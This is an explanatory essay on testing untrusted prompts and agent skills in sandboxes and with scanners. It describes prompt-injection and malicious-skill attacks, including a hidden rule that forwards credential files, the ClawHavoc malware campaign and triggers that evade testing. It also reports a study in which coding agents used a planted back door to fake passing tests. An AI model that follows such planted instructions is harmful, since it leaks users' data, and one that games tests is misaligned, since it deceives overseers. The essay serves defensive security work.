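# Running untrusted prompts safely when their effect depends on the model

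## What a sandbox does for code and what changes with a prompt

In computer security, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits and records what programs do inside it. Defenders use one to run a program they do not trust, such as an email attachment or a file from an infected machine. The program gets its own files and memory and little or no network access, often inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the defender can wipe and restore).

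A sandbox can contain a program and let a defender observe it. Containment limits the damage, because whatever the program deletes, encrypts or steals belongs to the sandbox rather than a real machine. Observation records what the program does, including the files it opens, the other programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Some sandboxes do only one of these. Malware analysts mostly want the record, while a web browser confines the code of every page it opens, usually without anyone studying what the code does.

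People now also download text from strangers and give it to AI systems that can act on it. Such text is a prompt, meaning any text that reaches a language model and can shape what the model does. It may contain harmful instructions. Trying it in a sandbox first is the obvious precaution, but this is less informative for a prompt than for a program, because a prompt has no behaviour until a model interprets it.

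### One afternoon with WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, hit hospital systems across Britain. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, known online as MalwareTech, ran a sample that afternoon in a virtual machine where he had put fake files. The malware encrypted the files, displayed its ransom page and began trying to reach random machines through the port that Windows uses for file sharing. The virtual machine contained the damage, so Hutchins lost nothing. It also let him observe the connection attempts, which suggested that WannaCry spread from machine to machine by itself, without anyone opening an email.

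Hutchins had also noticed the sample contacting an unregistered web address, and he registered it, as he routinely did with such addresses. Soon afterwards another analyst ran the same file and got no result. Hutchins ran it again later that day and got no result either. He then changed a setting so that the connection to the address would fail, and when he ran the file once more, the ransomware activated. The code tried to connect to the address and quit if it succeeded.

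The reason for the check remains unclear. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to detect sandboxes, some of which answer every web request, even for addresses that do not exist. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found both this theory and the popular one of a deliberate off switch unsatisfactory, because there are much better ways to do either. He said he did not know the real reason. Whatever the reason, the same file was ransomware in the early afternoon and inert by the evening because something had changed on the network.

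### What the analyst has to assume

To get from a run like this to a conclusion about other machines, an analyst has to assume three things.

- The interpreter in the test is the one used later. For a compiled program, the interpreter is the processor and the operating system. Two machines with the same version of Windows carry out the same instruction in the same way, so what happens on one is evidence about the other.
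- Harm crosses a boundary that the analyst can watch. A program that steals a file has to open the file and send it somewhere, and both requests go through the operating system, which is a convenient place to put a recorder.
- The program runs when started. Launching it is enough to bring out what it does.

For code, the actions a sandbox needs to watch for are quite well understood. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 tests for environments that run untrusted code, particularly code written by language models. The tests try to collect information about the system, explore and alter files, change file permissions, contact the outside world in eight different ways, and do direct damage such as filling the disk or seizing administrator rights. A system can log or refuse each of these actions if it is configured well. When the team ran the tests on a working installation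 of Dyff, a framework for evaluating AI systems, they mostly confirmed that the setup was sound, but also found exposed environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system, sometimes including secrets) that needed a closer look.

Malware authors have worked against these assumptions for years. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware communicates with its operators and how defenders detect it, describes several methods. Some malware looks for signs of an analysis tool, or for differences between a real machine and a simulated one, which undermines the assumption of a common interpreter. Some waits until a particular condition holds, and some stalls before doing anything harmful, so starting the program is no longer enough to reveal what it does. Sandboxing remains a core technique, but *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*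 (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) calls it fragile because it depends on malware mistaking the sandbox for a real machine. Defenders first removed the traces of virtualisation, then moved some analysis to physical hardware, and most recently began to age their sandboxes artificially so that they look used.

Code and prompts can both behave differently under test, so the difference between them is partly one of degree. But an attacker has to build that behavior into a program, while a prompt can have it without anyone planning it.

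### Models, agents and the software around them

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. It does these things through a harness, ordinary software that feeds the model text and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is structured output that names a tool, such as one for reading files, and supplies the details, such as which file to read. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. Claude Code and Codex, which programmers use to write and run software, are well-known examples.

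Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a downloads folder. The harness passes the request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model produces a tool call to list the folder. The harness executes the call and adds the file names to the model's input. The model then produces another call, perhaps to move a file, and the process repeats until the job is finished. Everything reaches the model as text, including the user's request, the file names, and the contents of any document it opens.

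That arrangement makes prompt injection possible. An attacker hides instructions in material the model was meant to treat as data, such as a web page the user asked the agent to summarise. If the model follows them, the harness will carry out the resulting tool calls much as it carries out any others, so the attacker does not have to break into anything in the usual sense.

In *Sandbox Your Prompts*, an early proposal, Rickard argued that injection becomes a real problem once a model can do more than return text, such as query a database or call an outside service. He mentioned one awkward case, in which an image in the model's reply leaks data. He proposed leaving the model outside the sandbox and restricting everything next to it: the files it can reach, the tools, the credentials and the open parts of the network. A database password, for example, would go to the step that needs it and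 never appear in the prompt.

Containment carries over to agents fairly well. If the harness cannot reach the user's bank, no prompt will make it do so, whichever model reads the prompt. Observation carries over much less well, because watching an agent handle an untrusted prompt shows only what one model did with that text on one occasion. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to give that result.

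### Text to read and text to follow

Untrusted prompts come in two sorts, and defences that suit one can be useless for the other. One sort is meant to be data, such as a web page from which the agent should extract the opening hours or the price without following any instructions. Here a defender can aim for a strict rule that nothing written on the page may determine which actions the agent takes.

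Skills are shareable folders of natural-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability such as editing spreadsheets or tracking prices. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single marketplace listed over 40,000 skills within months of the format becoming an open standard in late 2025, and that the overwhelming majority came from the community without any vetting. An agent treats a loaded skill's text as trusted instructions, and the scripts run with whatever privileges the agent has. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, points out that a malicious skill can therefore act through the user's logged-in sessions and needs no conventional exploit.

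Applying the strict rule for web pages to a skill would defeat the skill's purpose, since the user installed it to influence the agent. The defender has to answer a much harder question about intentions and consequences, which is whether the skill contains anything the user would have refused. A skill can also involve both kinds of text. For example, the agent should follow a skill for summarising news articles, but only read the articles that the skill keeps bringing in.

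### A skill that tidies files

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of a skill that is harmless on most days. Its main instructions describe how to organise the user's files, but a resource file in the skill's folder adds a rule to select files ending in .json and send them "for review". JSON is a plain-text format in which programs store settings and data, sometimes including the credentials that log them in to other services.

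The harm a skill does by forwarding files depends on who receives them and what they contain. If a folder holds holiday photographs, the skill's rule matches nothing, so it sends nothing. If the folder holds the settings of a video game, the skill sends out a copy of them, which is odd but hardly matters. If it contains a file of login credentials called auth.json, the same unedited skill gives a stranger access to the user's accounts. The skill's wording isn't suspicious in itself, because an office might well want a skill that forwards certain files to a colleague for review.

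None of the three assumptions behind the code sandbox holds reliably here. The rule is written in English and takes effect only if a model reads it and acts on it; another model, or the same model on another run, may skip it. The boundary still exists, since the harness can record an upload, but the user asked the agent to read files, and sending them could pass for part of the job. A skill that merely slanted the agent's advice to the user would leave even less evidence for the harness to record. Running the skill also proves very little, because a tester who runs it on an empty folder will see nothing suspicious unless she put a fake credentials file there first.

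Lan and Xiao trace the difficulty to three things that a skill's behavior depends on: the user's request, the environment (files, tools, outside services, and anything the agent has stored from earlier sessions), and the course of the execution, because a harmful action may only emerge over several steps. A conventional program can depend on all of these too, but even benign skills normally do, so a tester cannot treat variation in behavior as a warning sign.

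### ClawHavoc

Many malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, a public marketplace, at the start of 2026. SC Media describes ClawHub as the place where users find skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent (formerly called Moltbot and Clawdbot) that had become popular as a personal and professional assistant. The Hacker News (2026) traced the problem to ClawHub being open by default, which let anyone upload skills.

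The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. It attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote its report in the voice of the OpenClaw agent that had helped with the audit, but the company says a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

Each skill in the campaign came with professional-looking documentation, including a prerequisites section with instructions to first install additional software, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, a known product that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers chose disguises that users were likely to look for, with 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 posing as YouTube utilities, and 29 using names that a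 user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

Accounts differ on whether the user or the agent was supposed to follow the directions. Koi and OpenSourceMalware, which reported the campaign separately, describe a user following them. OpenSourceMalware also stressed that the campaign needed no technical exploit. Ji and colleagues describe the agent fetching and running the malware. Trend Micro, another security company, studied 39 skills that overlapped heavily with Koi's list and found that either could happen, depending partly on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the installation stopped. With GPT-4o, an older model, the agent either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it.

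The totals should be read with some caution. By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8 percent. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports at least 1,184 malicious skills. Koi and Antiy are both security companies, and Koi used its report to launch a scanning tool. Still, several teams reported the same campaign, and even the lowest count is high for a marketplace whose products run with the user's access.

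Most of ClawHavoc would probably not have defeated an ordinary sandbox if somebody had carried out the fake installation inside one, because the harm came from a conventional program. The six malicious skills outside the main campaign included harder cases. Two contained working search tools for a betting site with a backdoor in the search function, so the attacker got in when somebody used the skill rather than when they installed it. Another posed as a weather tool and needed no separate malware, only a short script that read the agent's own configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address. In the file-tidying skill, a sentence of English takes the place of such a script.

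## Why the same prompt acts differently across models and runs

The script in the malicious weather tool would send out the agent's configuration file on any computer that could run it. The forwarding rule in the file-tidying skill is less predictable. One model may send the files when another does not, and the same model may send them in one run but not in a later one.

An analyst can describe a prompt's effect in a given setting exactly, but only as a probability distribution over traces. A trace is the record of one run: the model's outputs, its tool calls, and the file and network activity that followed. In a trial run, a tester runs an untrusted prompt in a sandbox to see what it makes the model do, and gets one trace from that distribution.

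### From the next word to a whole run

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *IMPROMPT*, a proposed programming language for prompts, describe the result as a probability distribution over responses. They calculate the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it.

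With an agent, tool results enter the text between the model's outputs, so the product needs extra factors:

P(trace) = A₁ × R₁ × A₂ × R₂ × …

A₁ is the probability of the model's first output given everything it has read. R₁ is the probability that the tool then returns the result it did, A₂ is the probability of the model's second output given all of that, and so on. Five things determine these numbers:

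- The prompt, which here means the skill's main instructions and the resource file with the forwarding rule.
- The model version. Some models will follow the rule readily, and others will stop and ask the user.
- The surrounding context, including the user's request, earlier conversation, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the request). If the user only wants some photographs renamed, the model may never open the resource file.
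- The environment, meaning the files, tools and network connections that the agent finds. The rule does nothing in a folder without .json files.
- The sampling, or how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities.

Replacing the harness can change every factor in the product because the harness supplies much of the context and controls the tools, even though it isn't a separate factor.

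The same skill text can send files at different rates depending on the model and the folder. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model opens the resource file in half of all runs, follows the rule in a fifth of those runs, and finds a matching .json file in one folder out of ten. The skill then sends a file in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 of runs, or 1 percent. With a model that follows the rule nine times out of ten after reading it, the rate is 4.5 percent. With the original model and a matching file in every folder, it is 10 percent.

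### Why prompts are not portable

Prompts have no equivalent of a processor's instruction set, the published list of operations it can carry out and the exact effect of each. Wu and colleagues point out that languages designed for writing prompts also lack a fixed set of low-level instructions, so their meaning depends on how a particular system turns them into input for a model.

*Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) treats the model as the environment in which a prompt runs and compares it with an ordinary one. An ordinary environment typically gives the same output for the same input, reports errors, and lets an engineer step through a program line by line. A model usually produces some response even when it has misunderstood the prompt, and the engineer can only change the wording and try again. If the forwarding rule in a suspicious skill has no effect, an investigator may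 not be able to tell from the trace whether the model rejected the rule, misread it or overlooked it.

Developers have the same trouble with harmless prompts. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), an IBM proposal for marking up text for models, lists poor portability among the basic shortcomings of prompting. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so organisations that have polished their prompts hesitate to switch models. Conventional programs can move between machines because a compiler or virtual machine translates them while preserving what they do. It's hard to see how anyone could build an equivalent for prompts, because a model's response to a sentence comes from its training, and developers use different training data and reward different behaviour.

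The same applies to how models separate instructions from data. Developers train models to give some parts of the input more authority than others, but Hind and colleagues note that the usual labels for system, user and assistant text don't reliably enforce this separation. Whether a model obeys a sentence in a resource file therefore depends partly on the model.

### The same attack on different models

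*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested whether text inserted into a prompt template could make four models abandon their task and print a marker the attacker had chosen. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 97 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 mini in 96 percent, GPT-4o mini in 68 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. GPT-4.1 mini is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was about as easy to hijack, so a model's age is a poor guide to its resistance. Replacing certain special characters in the inserted text with harmless codes, a standard precaution on websites, reduced the rate for GPT-4o mini to 54 percent but hardly affected GPT-4.1 mini.

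Models also differ in what they will do with tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's chosen action in about 16 percent of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1 to 3 percent.

How models rank in vulnerability depends on the harm, so a tester can't rely on testing only the weakest one. *Bad Memory* (2026) examined attacks that hide instructions in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Attempts to steal credentials worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the newer GPT-5.5. But when the hidden text promoted a payment card, GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten trials.

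The harness, the software around the model, also affects what a prompt does. *SkillHarm* (2026) attacked coding agents through malicious skills, then moved two models into a different harness, OpenCode, to separate the harness's effect from the model's. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable in OpenCode than in Codex. In one of the two attack settings, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded much more often in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so some of its apparent resistance had come from the harness. The model also mattered, since Opus 4.7 was still the safer of the two when both ran in OpenCode.

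This variation does not protect users from a well-made attack. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), the same malicious skills took effect without changes in all four agent set-ups tested.

### A sentence about a puzzle

The surrounding context can change an agent's behavior even when nobody has written anything malicious. Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, asked coding agents to write a small function that passed five tests. The program that ran the tests had a planted back door that made it report full marks if a certain override file existed. Each trial ran in a fresh container (a lightweight sandbox) without network access.

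Every system prompt gave the agent a role and told it to "always respect all rules and access policies". Only one sentence varied between prompts, and Mouzouni wrote 37 versions of it to test a dozen ideas about what might lead an agent to break those rules, such as a bonus, a deadline, flattery, or the assurance that nothing in the container would last. Five models received all 37 versions: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

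Most of the sentences had no detectable effect. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to use the back door in at most 2 percent of trials. The rate was 38 to 40 percent when a sentence in the prompt described the task as a puzzle that might have hidden clues, and 32 to 34 percent when it described a capture-the-flag contest, a security game in which players hunt for a hidden string. On three other models, one or both of these sentences produced rates of 8 to 20 percent. GPT-4.1 never tried in 1,850 trials.

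Mouzouni's explanation is that the sentence changed what the agents took the job to be, so that it included looking for hidden files. In his view, they didn't decide to break the rule. The results fit this explanation, but he acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish it from others, such as the sentence making exploration more likely.

Mouzouni tried so many sentences that some of the increases could be chance. After he corrected for this, only the increases from the puzzle, the contest, and a sentence that mentioned hidden easter eggs remained significant for Claude Sonnet 4. The smaller increases in other models are less certain. Mouzouni also counted a trial whenever a tool call contained a word such as "override" or "bypass", which measures whether the agent looked for a back door, not whether it used one to cheat. Still, the effect on Claude Sonnet 4 is too large to be noise,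 and a company could easily put such a sentence in a system prompt to make a coding exercise more fun.

In a further experiment, Mouzouni varied the type of back door in the environment. With the same puzzle sentence, Claude Sonnet 4 went after the back door in 40 percent of trials when it was an override file, 68 percent when it was a secret stored in an environment variable, and 2 percent when it was a setting in a configuration file. One command was enough to reveal the environment variable, and Claude went after it in 12 of 100 trials even with the ordinary prompt.

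Mouzouni also compared four OpenAI models by release date. Averaged over five of the most effective sentences, the rate was about 9 percent for o4-mini (April 2025), 7 percent for GPT-5-mini (August 2025), and under 1 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for GPT-5.4-nano (both March 2026). Better safety training may be the reason, but Mouzouni warns that the models differ in other ways and that the smallest may not be capable enough to find the back door. Either way, a test of o4-mini would have been a poor guide to the models released 11 months later.

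### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At ordinary settings, the software sometimes picks a less likely token, which is why a chatbot can answer the same question in different words. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should produce the same output every time.

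The same prompt often produces different outputs across runs, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

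Thinking Machines Lab shows that the same prompt can get different responses from the same model mainly because the server's load varies. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of its response from a different text. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors for finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but this isn't the main cause, since the same multiplication on the same processor gives identical results even when repeated a thousand times.

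The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With modified software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the faster of two modified versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

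Whoever runs the server can therefore remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a program for serving models. People who use a model through a company's online service usually can't apply the fix themselves. It also doesn't guarantee that two installations will produce the same output. In controlled experiments, Yuan et al.'s *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can also diverge with the hardware, software and numerical precision.

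Repeatable output helps a tester replay a suspicious run, but it can make a poor safety test. Suppose the model's decision to follow the forwarding rule depends on one token, with a 20 percent chance that the token is unsafe. At temperature zero the model picks the safe token every time, so a thousand runs will all look safe. A user who runs the same model at an ordinary temperature will lose files in one run out of five.

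### How much thirty clean runs prove

Suppose a tester runs a skill n times under fixed conditions and sees nothing harmful. If the skill causes harm at a rate of p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If a skill shows no harmful behavior in 30 test runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful behavior is 9.5 percent. A skill that steals credentials at that rate would still pass all 30 runs about one time in twenty.

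| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harmful rate | Chance of seeing at least one harmful run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 95.0% |

If the skill causes harm in 0.1 percent of runs, 10,000 uses will produce ten harmful runs on average, and almost certainly at least one. Thirty trial runs would probably not include a harmful one. The tester needs about 2,995 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, which is a lot when the model has to work through a whole task in each run.

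The same arithmetic applies to published results. *Bad Memory* used ten trials for each case, and a zero in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. Mouzouni planned 50 trials for each combination of model and sentence, so a zero there is compatible with a rate of up to nearly 6 percent. GPT-4.1's zero in 1,850 trials lowers the bound to about 0.16 percent, but only for the average over all the different sentences.

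Changing the test conditions often helps more than adding runs. In the invented example, the skill sent a file in 1 percent of runs, so 30 runs would have a 26 percent chance of catching it. If the tester puts a .json file in every folder, the rate rises to 10 percent and 30 runs have a 96 percent chance of catching it. With the original folders, she would need about 315 runs for the same chance.

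### When an attacker picks the conditions

The calculation assumes that the test runs and later uses are independent draws from the same distribution. Careless testing can break this assumption even without an attacker. If all thirty test runs use the same empty folder, the table's 9.5 percent applies only to the skill's behavior in that folder.

An attacker can deliberately make a prompt behave differently in the sandbox than on the target machine, for example by adding a trigger, a condition that must hold before the harmful instruction takes effect. If the condition never holds in the sandbox, the true harmful rate there is zero, and running the prompt 3,000 times instead of 30 won't expose the harm. On the target machine, the rate could be close to 100 percent.

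Attackers can also revise their text until it works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on seven web-browsing agents, with 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4 percent of tasks. An automated attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task and could rewrite the injection in response to what the agent did. Success rose to 31 percent against Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95 percent against the other five. Part of the increase must come from having 64 attempts, which a real attacker can also make.

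GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the fixed injections, which succeeded 0.49 percent of the time on GPT-5.5 and 2.05 percent on Sonnet 5. But it did much worse than Sonnet 5 against the adaptive attacker. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can therefore be misleading even when it is used only to compare the safety of two models.

### Forecasting what the test was too small to show

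If the conditions do stay the same, a tester can learn more from a small sample than the 3/n rule suggests. Even when a run produces no harmful output, the query had some probability of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Two queries may both look safe after one try, even though one has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-fifty chance.

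A tester can estimate how dangerous the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000 will be without having seen it. She collects perhaps 1,000 queries and estimates the elicitation probability p of each, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's token probabilities directly. She converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. She then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Theory suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, which she can extend to estimate the scores of rarer queries.

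Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the single worst query, 72 percent were that close. Forecasts that are too low matter most, because they make a model look safer than it is. In those same settings, 34 percent of the method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

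If n queries each run once, and query i independently has probability pᵢ of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This combined risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause harm. Similarly, a popular skill can be likely to harm someone even if the chance of harm to each user is small.

To apply the method to the file-tidying skill, a tester could write 1,000 ordinary requests and estimate the chance of an upload for each. Nobody seems to have shown that the method works for long agent runs. It also can't extrapolate if every estimate is zero, so the tester would have to run each request many times unless she could read the probabilities directly. A factor of ten is also a wide margin of error when deciding whether to install something.

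The larger problem is that the forecasts assume later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that they didn't study changes in that distribution, and that real adversaries may adapt. The method can help with accidents and with attackers who keep trying the same sort of thing, but it can't forecast a condition that an attacker has kept out of the test.

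Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the dependence on the prompt distribution explicit by defining a reproducible way of generating random prompts. They then search in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most extreme responses and generating similar ones. Because they know what fraction they keep at each stage, they can estimate how rare the final behavior is. If each stage keeps a tenth, three stages reach behaviors with a probability of one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers.

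The estimates varied substantially between models and between ways of generating prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates shouldn't be read as rates for real use. The search also relies on degrees of severity. An answer can be somewhat too long, but an agent either uploads a credentials file or doesn't, so the search has less information to guide it.

### When a verdict expires

Antivirus companies can identify a known malicious program by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and send the verdict to all their customers. A skill's hash identifies only its text, but its behavior depends on more than the text. Marking a skill as safe therefore means almost nothing unless the result specifies the exact model version, the harness and its version, the system prompt and user requests, the files and tools available, the sampling settings, and the number of runs. A usable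 result for the file-tidying skill might be that a named model in a named harness uploaded nothing in 30 runs, with a fake credentials file in the folder and three specified requests. The tester could add that upload rates up to 9.5 percent remain possible under those conditions.

A clean test result is no longer reliable once the model, its setup or the skill changes. The clearest case is a new model version, which can arrive without the user doing anything if the model runs on someone else's server. The skill should also be tested again after a change to the harness or system prompt, after the agent gains a tool, a permission, another skill or saved instructions in its memory, and after any edit to the skill itself or the material it downloads. A change of server hardware probably matters less, though it can still alter individual runs.

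A result can also become inadequate as more people use a skill, even if nothing else changes. Thirty clean runs may be reasonable evidence for one person who plans to use the skill twice, but they are weak evidence of what will happen once 10,000 people have installed it.

A harmful result stays useful for longer than a harmless one. If an agent follows the forwarding rule and uploads the fake credentials in one run out of 30, the tester can find the rule in the trace. A later model may ignore the rule in every test, but the rule will still be in the skill, and someone else may still be using the older model.

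## What can be learned about a prompt without running it

A defender can look for the forwarding rule in the file-tidying skill before any model acts on it. Security researchers call this a static scan. It can find an instruction that a test would never have triggered, and it usually takes fewer resources than dozens of trial runs. But a scan only shows that an instruction is there, so the analyst still has to predict what a model will do with it.

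### Rules and judges

The simplest scanners match patterns. An analyst writes a rule for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, and software searches every skill for that text. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but rules written for code are of little use on English. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a test of three established code scanners on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. The scanners missed 32 to 42 percent of the vulnerable skills and detected no prompt injection. Analysts can write rules for English phrases too, but an attacker can word a request to forward a file in a great many ways. In *SkillsMetric*, Zhang (2026) lists 16 types of attack on skills, only eight of which are in code.

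Other scanners ask a language model whether the skill is malicious. This judge can recognise the forwarding rule however it is phrased. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillSentry* that such a judge may also accept a plausible excuse for a harmful step, or reject a legitimate skill that needs sensitive access. Because the judge is a model reading untrusted text, its verdict can change with the model version, and an attacker can try to influence it.

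Judges cost more to run than rules, so some scanners send them only the suspicious parts of a skill. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes one called Locate-and-Judge, in which a small model ranks the passages and a larger one reads those at the top. On one test set, the small model ranked the problem passage first in only 19 percent of cases, so a judge that read only the top passage would usually have missed the problem.

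Many working scanners combine methods. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* uses pattern rules, a judge, and an analysis of how data moves through the code. Its documentation warns that a scan with no findings doesn't guarantee that the skill is safe.

Unit 42's method, BIV, compares the capabilities claimed in a skill's description with those it finds in the skill. It uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, including network access, file access and the use of credentials. The file-tidying skill would probably fail this comparison because its description doesn't mention the upload. But many honest skills could also fail because their descriptions are incomplete, and a dishonest author could pass by describing the upload as a backup feature.

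### Turning instructions into a program

A skill can also divide an attack between its written instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that tells the agent to run a backup script after every edit, which looks like good practice. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed outside server, which a legitimate skill might also do. An analyst has to read both the instructions and the script to notice that the skill sends out every presentation the user edits.

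Zhao and colleagues built the Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS) to analyse the two together. It works in six steps.

1. Ordinary software cuts the skill's main file into separate instructions, using its headings, lists and code blocks as boundaries.
2. A language model translates each instruction into short statements that look like Python, a common programming language. It may use only functions from a fixed list, which covers actions such as reading files, running commands, contacting the network and installing packages. Advice on formatting, for example, produces no statements.
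3. Software checks the translation. Every function must be on the list and every variable must already exist. Faulty statements go back to the model with a description of the errors. SCS also repairs lost connections, for example where the model wrote a file's name instead of referring to the contents that an earlier statement had read.
4. SCS draws a graph of which statements use the results of which others, and joins it to a similar graph of the skill's scripts.
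5. It labels each piece of data and follows the labels through the graph, a technique known as taint tracking.
6. It applies fixed security rules to the labelled graph.

An instruction to read a credentials file and send it to an outside address would become something like this:

```
contents = read_file("auth.json")
http_post(address, contents)
```

Each label has three parts: a trust level t from 0 (fully trusted) to 3 (untrusted), a sensitivity level s from 0 (public) to 4 (secret), and a set c of the operations that produced the data. When a statement combines two pieces of data, SCS combines their labels:

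(t₁, s₁, c₁) ⊔ (t₂, s₂, c₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂)

When two inputs are combined, the result takes the lower trust level and the higher sensitivity level of the two. If an agent pastes a secret key into a public report, the whole report gets a sensitivity of 4. One security rule flags any data with a sensitivity of 3 or more that reaches a function that sends data over the network. Another flags data that was hidden in an encoding and later reaches a function that runs commands.

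SCS uses the model mainly for translation and fixed rules for nearly all security decisions. The exception is text that seems to tell the agent to ignore its own safety rules. SCS uses a model to determine whether the skill is giving that instruction or only quoting it, as a skill about security might.

Zhao and colleagues tested the translation on 400 instructions, each from a different ClawHub skill. They counted a translation as correct only if it included the required operations, added no unsupported ones, kept file names and addresses, preserved the connections between steps, and produced nothing where nothing was needed. Five language models got between 92.5 and 94.5 percent right. That's good for single instructions, but an attack may depend on several. If it depends on three, and each has an independent 94 percent chance of being translated correctly, all three will be correct only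 83 percent of the time. The sample also came from ordinary marketplace skills, so we can't infer much from it about text written to confuse the translator.

SCS could represent the file-tidying skill's forwarding rule as a search for .json files followed by an upload, but even a perfect translation wouldn't show whether those files contain secrets, because SCS has no access to the user's folder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SCS can recognise a well-known credentials path as sensitive but still miss secrets in a file with an uninformative name.

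### How well scanners do on a benchmark

Zhao and colleagues compared SCS with seven other methods on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, all checked by hand. They tested each method that needs a language model with five different models. The table shows SCS and five of the other methods: AI-Infra-Guard from Tencent, Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector from NVIDIA, the research system MalSkills, and SkillFortify, which uses only fixed rules. Recall is the share of malicious skills caught. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills wrongly flagged, calculated from the accuracy and recall in the paper.

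| Scanner | Average recall | Range of recall across models | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95% | 90–98% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84% | 62–94% | 18% |
| Cisco's scanner | 90% | 81–98% | 53% |
| SkillSpector | 88% | 79–99% | 51% |
| MalSkills | 94% | 86–98% | 60% |
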